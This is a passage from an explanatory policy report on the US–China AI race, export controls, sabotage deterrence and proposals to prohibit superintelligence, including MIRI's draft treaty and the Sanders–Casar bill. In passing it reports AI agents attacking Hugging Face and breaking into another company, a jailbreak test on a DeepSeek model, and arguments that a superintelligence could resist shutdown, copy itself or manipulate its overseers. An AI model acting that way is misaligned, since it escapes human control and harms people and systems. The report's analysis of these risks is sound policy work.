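| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 96 months | 48 months | 24 months | 24 months |

The last column is the same at any speed. During 16 months at half speed, the leader makes 8 months' worth of progress, so it ends up 8 months behind where it would have been. Going slower uses up the lead faster but doesn't increase the delay.

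Amodei's argument about China rests on the same limit. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to neglect alignment or, if they avoid disaster, to be able to dominate democracies militarily.

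There is some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But that test measures how easily people can misuse a model, not whether developers can keep control of it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

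Amodei also wants more time than the present lead is likely to provide. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan therefore ends with global coordination, and he wants export controls to protect the lead until then.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project accepts the arithmetic but draws a different conclusion. He thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei differ mainly over how long alignment will take, as discussed in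 the previous section.

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but it may if Chinese labs progress partly by copying American models. *America First* speculates that coordination among US labs might then slow the whole frontier while preserving the US lead, and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from US models. But a rival that steals a finished model can erase the lead overnight.

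In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that a lead in months is the wrong thing to measure. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US lab could then slow to about 53 percent of full speed and still keep pace. If the two countries' models became equally good, the US could still run about nine times as many copies.

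The point about running more copies is stronger. If US labs had been moving 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs since 2023, their lead should now be well over a year, but most estimates are lower. Following is easier than leading, so Chinese labs may keep up with much less compute. A compute advantage is also less useful if China pools its chips in one project and American companies do not, an objection Parrack considers.

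### Estimates of the US lead over China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to 9 months behind.

Comparisons of test scores make the gap look smaller. The Stanford AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence measure that fell to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

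A gap of a few percent in index scores can correspond to a lag of months. In 2026, the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index, which Epoch AI equates with a lag of four months. That gap is roughly 5 percent of GPT-5.2's score of about 152 points. This comparison is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States.

Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that analysts can compare the Chinese model with the American model that scores just above or just below it, which biases the estimate in one direction or the other, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. All these methods use models that outsiders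 can test, so they miss systems that companies keep for themselves, which could make the real gap wider or narrower.

A reasonable estimate from the evidence is a lead of between four and nine months, which would allow a short unilateral slowdown but not the year or two that Amodei wants.

### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

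Anthropic argues that stricter controls could widen the US lead to 12 to 24 months, about as much time as Amodei asks for. More compute lets a lab train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at Chinese labs also name the shortage of compute as a main constraint. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on a rival model's outputs without permission.

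Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes several Chinese researchers, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the compute figures support part of it.

It is less clear that a lead in chips produces a lead in models. By Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, Chinese models narrowed the gap with US models even while China was short of chips, and its analysts describe Chinese firms' approach as leaner and more efficient. Anthropic responds that discovering algorithmic advances also requires compute, and that enforcement of export controls has been too weak. That response is hard to test, because supporters of the controls can take a wide gap as proof that they work and a narrow one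 as proof that they need tightening. Ahmed's report gives supporters modest evidence, since it lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese labs may fall further behind.

Critics also say that controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls and still have not closed the gap. The gap may last for a few more years but not for twenty, so the objection matters more to people who expect a long contest.

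Another objection is that controls make an agreement harder to reach. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants Beijing's cooperation on pacing while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Anthropic thinks talks will go better if the United States is well ahead. In the game, controls reduce what China can win by racing, but they also make stopping less attractive if it means staying behind for good. Offering to relax some controls in return for verified limits would ease that problem.

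### A national project or an allied partnership

A national project like the one the US-China commission recommended could pool the leading labs' compute and end the race among American companies, leaving fewer of the competing teams that *Racing to the Precipice* models. It could also give labs military-grade security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had then reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably be enough to stop cybercrime groups or insiders. A company would need a higher level to stop a capable state.

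The project's success depends on using some of its lead to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support for this. When all skills are public in the model, the leader's safety level equals its advantage over the second team divided by enmity, so a bigger lead makes the winner more careful. But officials who had justified a huge program by the need to win might find it hard to slow down near the end. A law could require the project to stop if it failed specified safety tests, though the same officials would probably run the tests.

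A larger lead could also frighten China into acting. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the US effort if it thought American companies were about to reach artificial general intelligence. Supporters rightly answer that a close race is also dangerous, because labs and governments under pressure neglect safety. Washington could lower the risk by telling Beijing what the project is for and what limits it will observe, but this would not reassure a government that expects the United States to use its advantage.

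A single government project could also give a president, or a small group of officials, power that no court or legislature could check. Congressional oversight and rules that divide authority over the AI system would help, but secrecy would weaken both.

An allied partnership is meant to reduce these problems. Belfield proposes a public-private project in which the United States and its allies jointly train frontier models at highly secure sites. Members would get access to advanced chips. The project would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one government or company. Allies could also contribute, since the supply of advanced chips depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

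More members mean slower decisions and more places for secrets to leak, though joint facilities with common security rules would limit the leaks. The time needed to build such institutions is a more serious problem. Belfield says it may take years or decades, whereas Amodei worries about agents that could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. A pilot could start sooner than the full partnership, but it would not control the other frontier labs. China might also see an allied project as the same threat, backed by more countries, unless the offer of a later agreement came early enough to be credible.

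### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how states could restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will not quietly let a rival build superintelligence, because they could lose whether or not the rival controls it. A state that bid for dominance would risk sabotage by the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

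The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy, then covertly damage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. To keep this from becoming a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps clear in advance, build large data centers away from cities and allow some inspection of one another's projects. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would invite this kind of attack. They also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and use AI to strengthen the US economy and military.

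In the second version of the race game, racing alone was worth 10 and a joint stop 8. If successful sabotage reduces the 10 to 0, a country does better to stop alongside its rival whenever sabotage has more than a 20 percent chance of success. Deterrence can therefore work even when most attacks would fail. But the threat is credible only if the state making it prefers the consequences of attacking, including the risk of war, to letting its rival win.

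A state may struggle to know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before a rival succeeds, on evidence that may be ambiguous. Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but a breakthrough in algorithms leaves no visible trace. Even OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had broken into another company. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that a state does not need precise knowledge to be alarmed, and that uncertainty about what would trigger an attack can make rivals more cautious. But uncertainty can also lead a state to attack a project that was never close to superintelligence.

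An attack might also cause only a short delay. A lab can keep copies of its models and spread its computing across many sites, and after one attack it has a strong reason to protect those sites better. Repeated sabotage could extend the delay, and even a few months might be enough to start negotiations. Advances in AI hacking also make covert sabotage easier, but they help the leading country most, which is the country others most need to deter.

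The most serious objection to MAIM is escalation, since a missile strike on an American or Chinese data center would be an attack on a nuclear power. Proponents reply that cyberattacks would come first, and that fear of worse would keep projects from going far enough to provoke a strike. The great powers have avoided war with each other for eighty years through nuclear deterrence, but there were several near misses, and nuclear deterrence did not require anyone to strike first. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how states may react than as a system they could rely on for long. It would be safer if the threat of sabotage pushed states toward an agreement with clear limits and inspections.

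### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

All these policies assume a rival that is trying to win. Some Chinese companies clearly want to build the most capable AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the long-term goal. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors and wants China to be the leading AI power. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI to coordinate groups of drones and support cyberattacks. Top Chinese labs are also starting to keep their best models private.

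Chinese government policy puts more emphasis on using AI widely. The State Council's "AI+" plan, published in August 2025, calls for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Anthropic itself notes Beijing's focus on economic integration and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). The AI Index, as Caixin Global summarizes it, shows the same difference. The United States produced more leading models, 50 to China's 30, while China was ahead in robots and scientific publications.

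China also divides its scarce chips among dozens of labs, whereas a government in an all-out race to superintelligence would probably concentrate them in one or two projects. This allocation could change quickly, and a secret program might not show up in any of these figures. Still, the public evidence fits a state that wants technological leadership and economic gains better than one that has made reaching superintelligence first its overriding goal.

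Beijing's intentions also partly depend on Washington's. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy shifted after 2021–2022 from preventing misuse of AI to stopping China. Chinese officials who see chip controls and hear American leaders talk about winning have reason to prepare for a race. The two governments have begun to talk, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident hotline. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged them to use that month's dialogue to discuss moderating the pace of development, arguing that not trying would be more foolish than trying.

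If China is not racing toward superintelligence, an agreement should be easier to reach, because Beijing would give up less by accepting limits. A unilateral American slowdown would still be risky. If American labs stopped advancing, Chinese labs could catch up by continuing at their present speed, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they would stop on their own.

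## Prohibiting superhuman AI now

People who expect superintelligence to escape human control see no prize in being the first country to build it, and they want governments to forbid it. They disagree about what exactly to forbid and for how long. Public debate often runs three demands together:

- A permanent ban forbids superintelligence for good.
- A conditional ban forbids it until something changes, such as scientists agreeing on how to build it safely.
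- A halt to frontier training stops developers from training more capable general-purpose models at all, including models well short of superintelligence.

These demands differ in which benefits they give up or delay. A permanent ban gives up everything superintelligence might do for people, so it has to pass the test Bostrom and Jones applied when they compared launching with never launching. A conditional ban only postpones those benefits. A halt to frontier training also postpones whatever the next few generations of ordinary models would have brought.

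A legislature can repeal even a permanent ban, so the practical difference between a permanent and a conditional ban is who must act to end it. To end a permanent ban, developers must persuade lawmakers to pass a new law. A conditional ban ends when someone certifies that its conditions are met, and the choice of certifier may matter more than the conditions themselves.

The main texts combine the demands in different ways. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October, and MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Andrea Miotti, who heads the London campaign group ControlAI, had published a shorter draft treaty with Akash Wasil in 2023. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) proposes both a permanent ban and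 a temporary pause.

| Text | What it would forbid | Definition of the forbidden thing | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft | Superintelligence, and any large training run | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Alignment methods with a long record of success, and controls on misuse |
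| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Building AI above a compute cap | An agreed amount of compute | A decision by the parties |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, and systems with listed "precursor" traits | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Further development of advanced AI | The most advanced systems | A federal regulator with safety rules and a review process |

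### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement is a few sentences long and includes no compute limit, enforcement plan or date. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They could agree partly because the text leaves so much open. For example, a company could comply with it and still train its next frontier model, if that model fell short of superintelligence.

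The two conditions for lifting the ban are hard to apply. Signers want it to stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. AI researchers still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, so a consensus looks distant. The ban would be effectively permanent if a determined minority of scientists could block consensus, but if a simple majority of AI researchers were enough, the people who build the technology would decide when to lift it. Public support is also hard to establish, because somebody has to choose between a referendum, a vote in parliament and an opinion poll, and decide which countries count.

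A law would have to settle all this. Supporters can fairly answer that a statement of principle comes before legal drafting, as it did with nuclear and chemical weapons. They can also point out that the conditions put the burden of proof on developers. At present a company may build any system it likes unless someone else shows that the system is dangerous.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers drafted a full treaty to show what such a prohibition would involve. Each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so, and to forbid activities that "materially advance" toward it.

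Inspectors could not apply the draft's definition of superintelligence, because nobody can safely test whether a model is able to destroy humanity. The draft therefore bases its working rules on compute limits and treats unauthorized development above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques from an approved list |
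| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using them, but nobody could train a successor of the same size. Although the draft is conditional and aimed at superintelligence, it would immediately halt frontier training. An international technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, and let those training runs exceed the limit under supervision.

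A second limit applies to chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. At full capacity, they could complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in a week, but one of 10²⁴ would take two years, so a group hiding a cluster of permitted size would need a long time to break the main rule. The draft also prohibits evading the limit by linking several small clusters or moving chips between sites.

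The most unusual provision restricts research into better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that such algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. After about two and a half years, one H100 could do the work of 16 today, and governments would eventually have to police home computers. MIRI would rather restrict the research, which it thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do, though it admits that banning research is normally a bad idea.

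The research limits also matter to the objection that a halt would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year during a ten-year halt, a developer could get about 59,000 times as much out of the same chips by the end. If the restrictions held the improvement to 10 percent a year, the developer could get only about 2.6 times as much. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a compute cap without research limits than to MIRI's draft.

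The draft is weaker on chips. It tracks new ones but doesn't stop factories from making them, so computing power could accumulate during the halt. MIRI acknowledges that a country that left the agreement might then move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would also end most present uses of AI. Raising the compute limit in small steps at the end of the halt would reduce the jump among countries that still complied, but it wouldn't restrain a country that had left.

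#### Countries outside the agreement

Countries that refuse to join could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, or the equipment to make them. Members would enforce this with export controls, and each would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development in non-member states. MIRI compares its text with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its researchers consider a single superintelligence anywhere as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they want stronger duties than that treaty imposes.

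The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, and every important decision would need both to agree. MIRI expects their influence to bring in nearly every other country. A country such as India or France might see this as two rivals freezing a technology they already lead and asking others to accept it. MIRI leaves room for more council members, but each one would slow decisions.

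The halt could last decades. MIRI suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and can run a globally monitored project. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power, and each added condition would bring the ban closer to being permanent.

#### Whether a ban gives governments too much power

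To enforce a halt, states would need to know who owns AI chips, what those chips are doing and which researchers are working on what. A government could misuse that knowledge against critics or commercial rivals. MIRI concedes the risk but argues that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI also notes that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and limits the publication of some nuclear research.

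The comparison with a private superintelligence persuades only people who think alignment could succeed, because nobody would control a misaligned system. MIRI considers success unlikely with present methods, so its own case for a ban has to rest on the risk of extinction. Someone more optimistic about alignment has to choose between two concentrations of power. The one created by a ban is easier to limit, because courts and legislatures can narrow an inspector's authority, whereas the owner of a superintelligence might be able to ignore them. That advantage is much smaller in a country without independent courts.

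### ControlAI's proposals

The treaty Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 centers on a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. The parties would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, commit to avoiding an arms race and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap.

In 2024 Miotti and several colleagues published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can break out of the environment their developers put them in. The second prohibition would have made the agents that attacked Hugging Face illegal before the attack. A fixed period is easier to write into law than a scientific consensus, but alignment might be solved in five years or still be unsolved after 20.

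Miotti (2026) has since urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place. The superintelligence ban would remain after the pause. Companies would then submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors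 compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. This would slow the growth of computing power without banning any particular model.

#### The definition of superintelligence

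Critics of every ban ask how a law can define something nobody has built. The September bill is open to this criticism. Its official summary defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. AI that only equals people in many fields would meet this definition, which is a lower bar than outperforming people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some existing models may already be close. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the legislation. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

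The ban also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes text that forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, are the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

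When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they told the press that current models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw the leading models now in use, as Reason argues. The ability to deceive, another listed trait, is broader still, because a model that can write a convincing villain can probably lie convincingly. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the new department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company keep a retrained model. But developers would struggle to remove the ability to deceive without making a general-purpose model much less useful.

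The wording matters even more because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't tell people clearly enough what they forbid. MIRI's approach avoids this problem because a developer can count FLOP before starting. MIRI cites a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to argue about which weapons were too destructive. Although a compute limit is clear, it measures danger poorly, and it will do so less accurately as algorithms improve.

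A workable law could forbid training above a compute limit and let a regulator set measurable thresholds for particular abilities. The regulator could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number, for instance. Reason reports that in November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawmakers could decide whether a doubling is too much, although companies would then have a reason to dispute the measurement. So the difficulty of defining superintelligence is a good argument against the bill as written but a weak one against prohibition in general.

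#### Cures and economic growth

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families.

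The benefits lost to a ban depend on which ban Congress chooses. A law against superintelligence alone would leave companies free to build better tools for drug discovery or engineering, so Castro's objection would apply mainly to the distant future. Casar himself hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. Castro has a strong case against the pause and the precursor list, because they would cover general-purpose models that scientists could use within a year or two. MIRI's exceptions for medicine would preserve some of the benefits, but a specialized medical model cannot do everything that a more capable general model can. Supporters have to argue that this loss is worth bearing. It plainly is if the risk is anywhere near what MIRI believes. If the risk is 5 percent, the median in the survey of researchers, it depends on how much safer the halt would make the eventual launch.

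#### Acting without China

The bill would take effect whether or not China did anything similar. It instructs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and it makes export controls part of the effort to stop superintelligence abroad. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, resist a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

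MIRI's researchers share some of that concern. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. If so, the bill would not be a permanent solution unless other countries joined. It could still be useful if a credible American ban made China more willing to negotiate. Sanders compares the task to the nuclear arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, although neither superpower disarmed unilaterally before those talks.

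### Why supporters want to stop before the danger appears

Most safety rules respond to known hazards. Supporters of prohibition want to act earlier for reasons specific to AI.

Supporters of a ban start from the fact that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly and uses compute only as a substitute. If the dangerous level lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ FLOP and nobody can say where, a developer who increases compute in steps may pass it before any test reveals the problem. A limit well below that range avoids this but also forbids many training runs that would have been harmless.

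Preventing a dangerous model is also easier than controlling one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which governments can find. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and a thief can copy it. Once such a model exists, governments would have to watch everyone with enough hardware to run it, which is much more intrusive.

Finally, supporters believe that a failure could not be undone. Their reasoning, as Miotti and three colleagues set it out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, is that a superintelligence would plan far better than people, so it would anticipate attempts to shut it down or change its goals. It could copy itself onto other hardware, manipulate the people in charge of it, or make itself so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. If any of these worked, people could not correct the mistake later. By contrast, a limit that turns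 out to be too strict delays progress by some years, and governments can relax it.

This asymmetry is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't determine where to set the limit. The same reasoning would support a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP, or a ban on computers. To choose a number, a government needs to estimate how likely a given model is to be dangerous, and supporters say nobody can do that with confidence. MIRI made a judgment call, picking a level at which existing models had caused no catastrophe and then leaving a margin for better algorithms.

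The argument for acting early also implies that a government adopting MIRI's 2025 draft today would need to add to it. MIRI wanted to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because such a system could keep finding better algorithms even after governments had capped training. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up that work. A halt on new training would leave existing models available, and MIRI accepts that controlling how people use them would take more invasive measures than its draft contains.

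#### Whether a ban is premature

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, but he thinks such rules come far too soon. He has compared regulating superintelligence to regulating jet engines in 1920, before any existed. Engineers made jets safe by building them, studying failures and improving the design. A regulator in 1920 would have known nothing about turbine blades or cabin pressure, so any rules would have been useless or harmful.

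The comparison is a good argument against detailed safety standards for systems nobody has designed. It also exposes a weakness in MIRI's draft agreement, whose limits assume that developers will keep using today's compute-intensive methods. MIRI recognizes that a method needing far fewer chips would undermine the agreement.

This argument works less well against a ban, which doesn't require a regulator to know how to make the technology safe. More importantly, a jet crash kills the people on board, and everyone else can still ground the fleet. LeCun's method assumes that failures will stay small enough to learn from, and supporters of a ban deny that they will. AI in 2026 also doesn't much resemble aviation in 1920. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and one has a model that its president says may count as artificial general intelligence. LeCun could still be right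 that superintelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet. If he is, a narrow ban on superintelligence would forgo few benefits in the meantime, while a halt to all frontier training would forgo many.

### Who has backed a ban

Axios describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress see the legislation as a priority for both lawmakers and potential Democratic presidential candidates.

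Some AI company employees support Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees who endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

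Many people who share the sponsors' concern do not call for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. In Britain, more than 100 members of Parliament and the House of Lords had by December 2025 joined a ControlAI campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, a weaker demand than Miotti himself makes.

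No national legislature has enacted a prohibition. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current term ends in January 2027. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress covering only recursive self-improvement, and said it might attract Republicans. That hope has some basis, since Sanders and Bannon both attended an AI conference in September. A narrower bill would also be easier to defend than the long list of traits, provided it defined recursive self-improvement. The September bill uses the term once without defining it.

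### Public opinion

Polls in the United States and Britain have found majority support for stopping or delaying AI more capable than people. Advocacy groups commissioned the polls that deal most directly with superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a US group that favors stronger regulation, asked about it in 2023, and ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute did so in 2025. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked about a general pause on AI research.

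| Who commissioned it | Sample | Date | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | April 2023 | A pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,118 Americans | September 2023 | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% agree |
| ControlAI | About 2,300 British adults | January 2025 | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% support |
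| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | September–October 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI, and when | 64% say never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

Poll results depend a good deal on the question. In ControlAI's poll, 87 percent of people supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, while 60 percent supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI. More than a quarter of the sample therefore wanted proof of safety but did not back the ban. A politician could quote either figure as public support for "stopping dangerous AI".

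The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent figure includes both people who want superhuman AI never to exist and people who would welcome it after enough testing, two demands that are often confused in this debate. Both groups would oppose building superhuman AI now, so the figure is good evidence of support for a conditional ban. But it gives little indication of how many people would accept the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

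Around the same time as the Rethink Priorities survey, the polling company YouGov tried several ways of asking about a pause and found 58 to 61 percent in favor. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favor and thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one in its survey.

People's understanding of the terms may also be changing. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If a poll now asks about banning superintelligence without defining it, respondents may think the question is about chatbots.

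People can also be concerned about AI without supporting a ban. In a 2026 poll that Cappelletti cites, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Someone worried about a data center's water use might want stricter local permits and have no view on superintelligence. Pollsters would learn more by telling people what would be lost under a ban, then asking whether they would still want one if China refused to join. The four surveys in the table also predate the Hugging Face attack, so they cannot show whether the attack changed public opinion.

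## How a prohibition would be checked, enforced and ended

A government is unlikely to stop its own AI companies unless it can see that rival governments are stopping theirs. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most detailed plan for this. Governments would track new chips, gather existing ones in declared data centers, monitor what the chips do, inspect suspicious sites and respond to violations.

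### Why compute is the usual point of control

Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). These chips fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm without leaving a trace.

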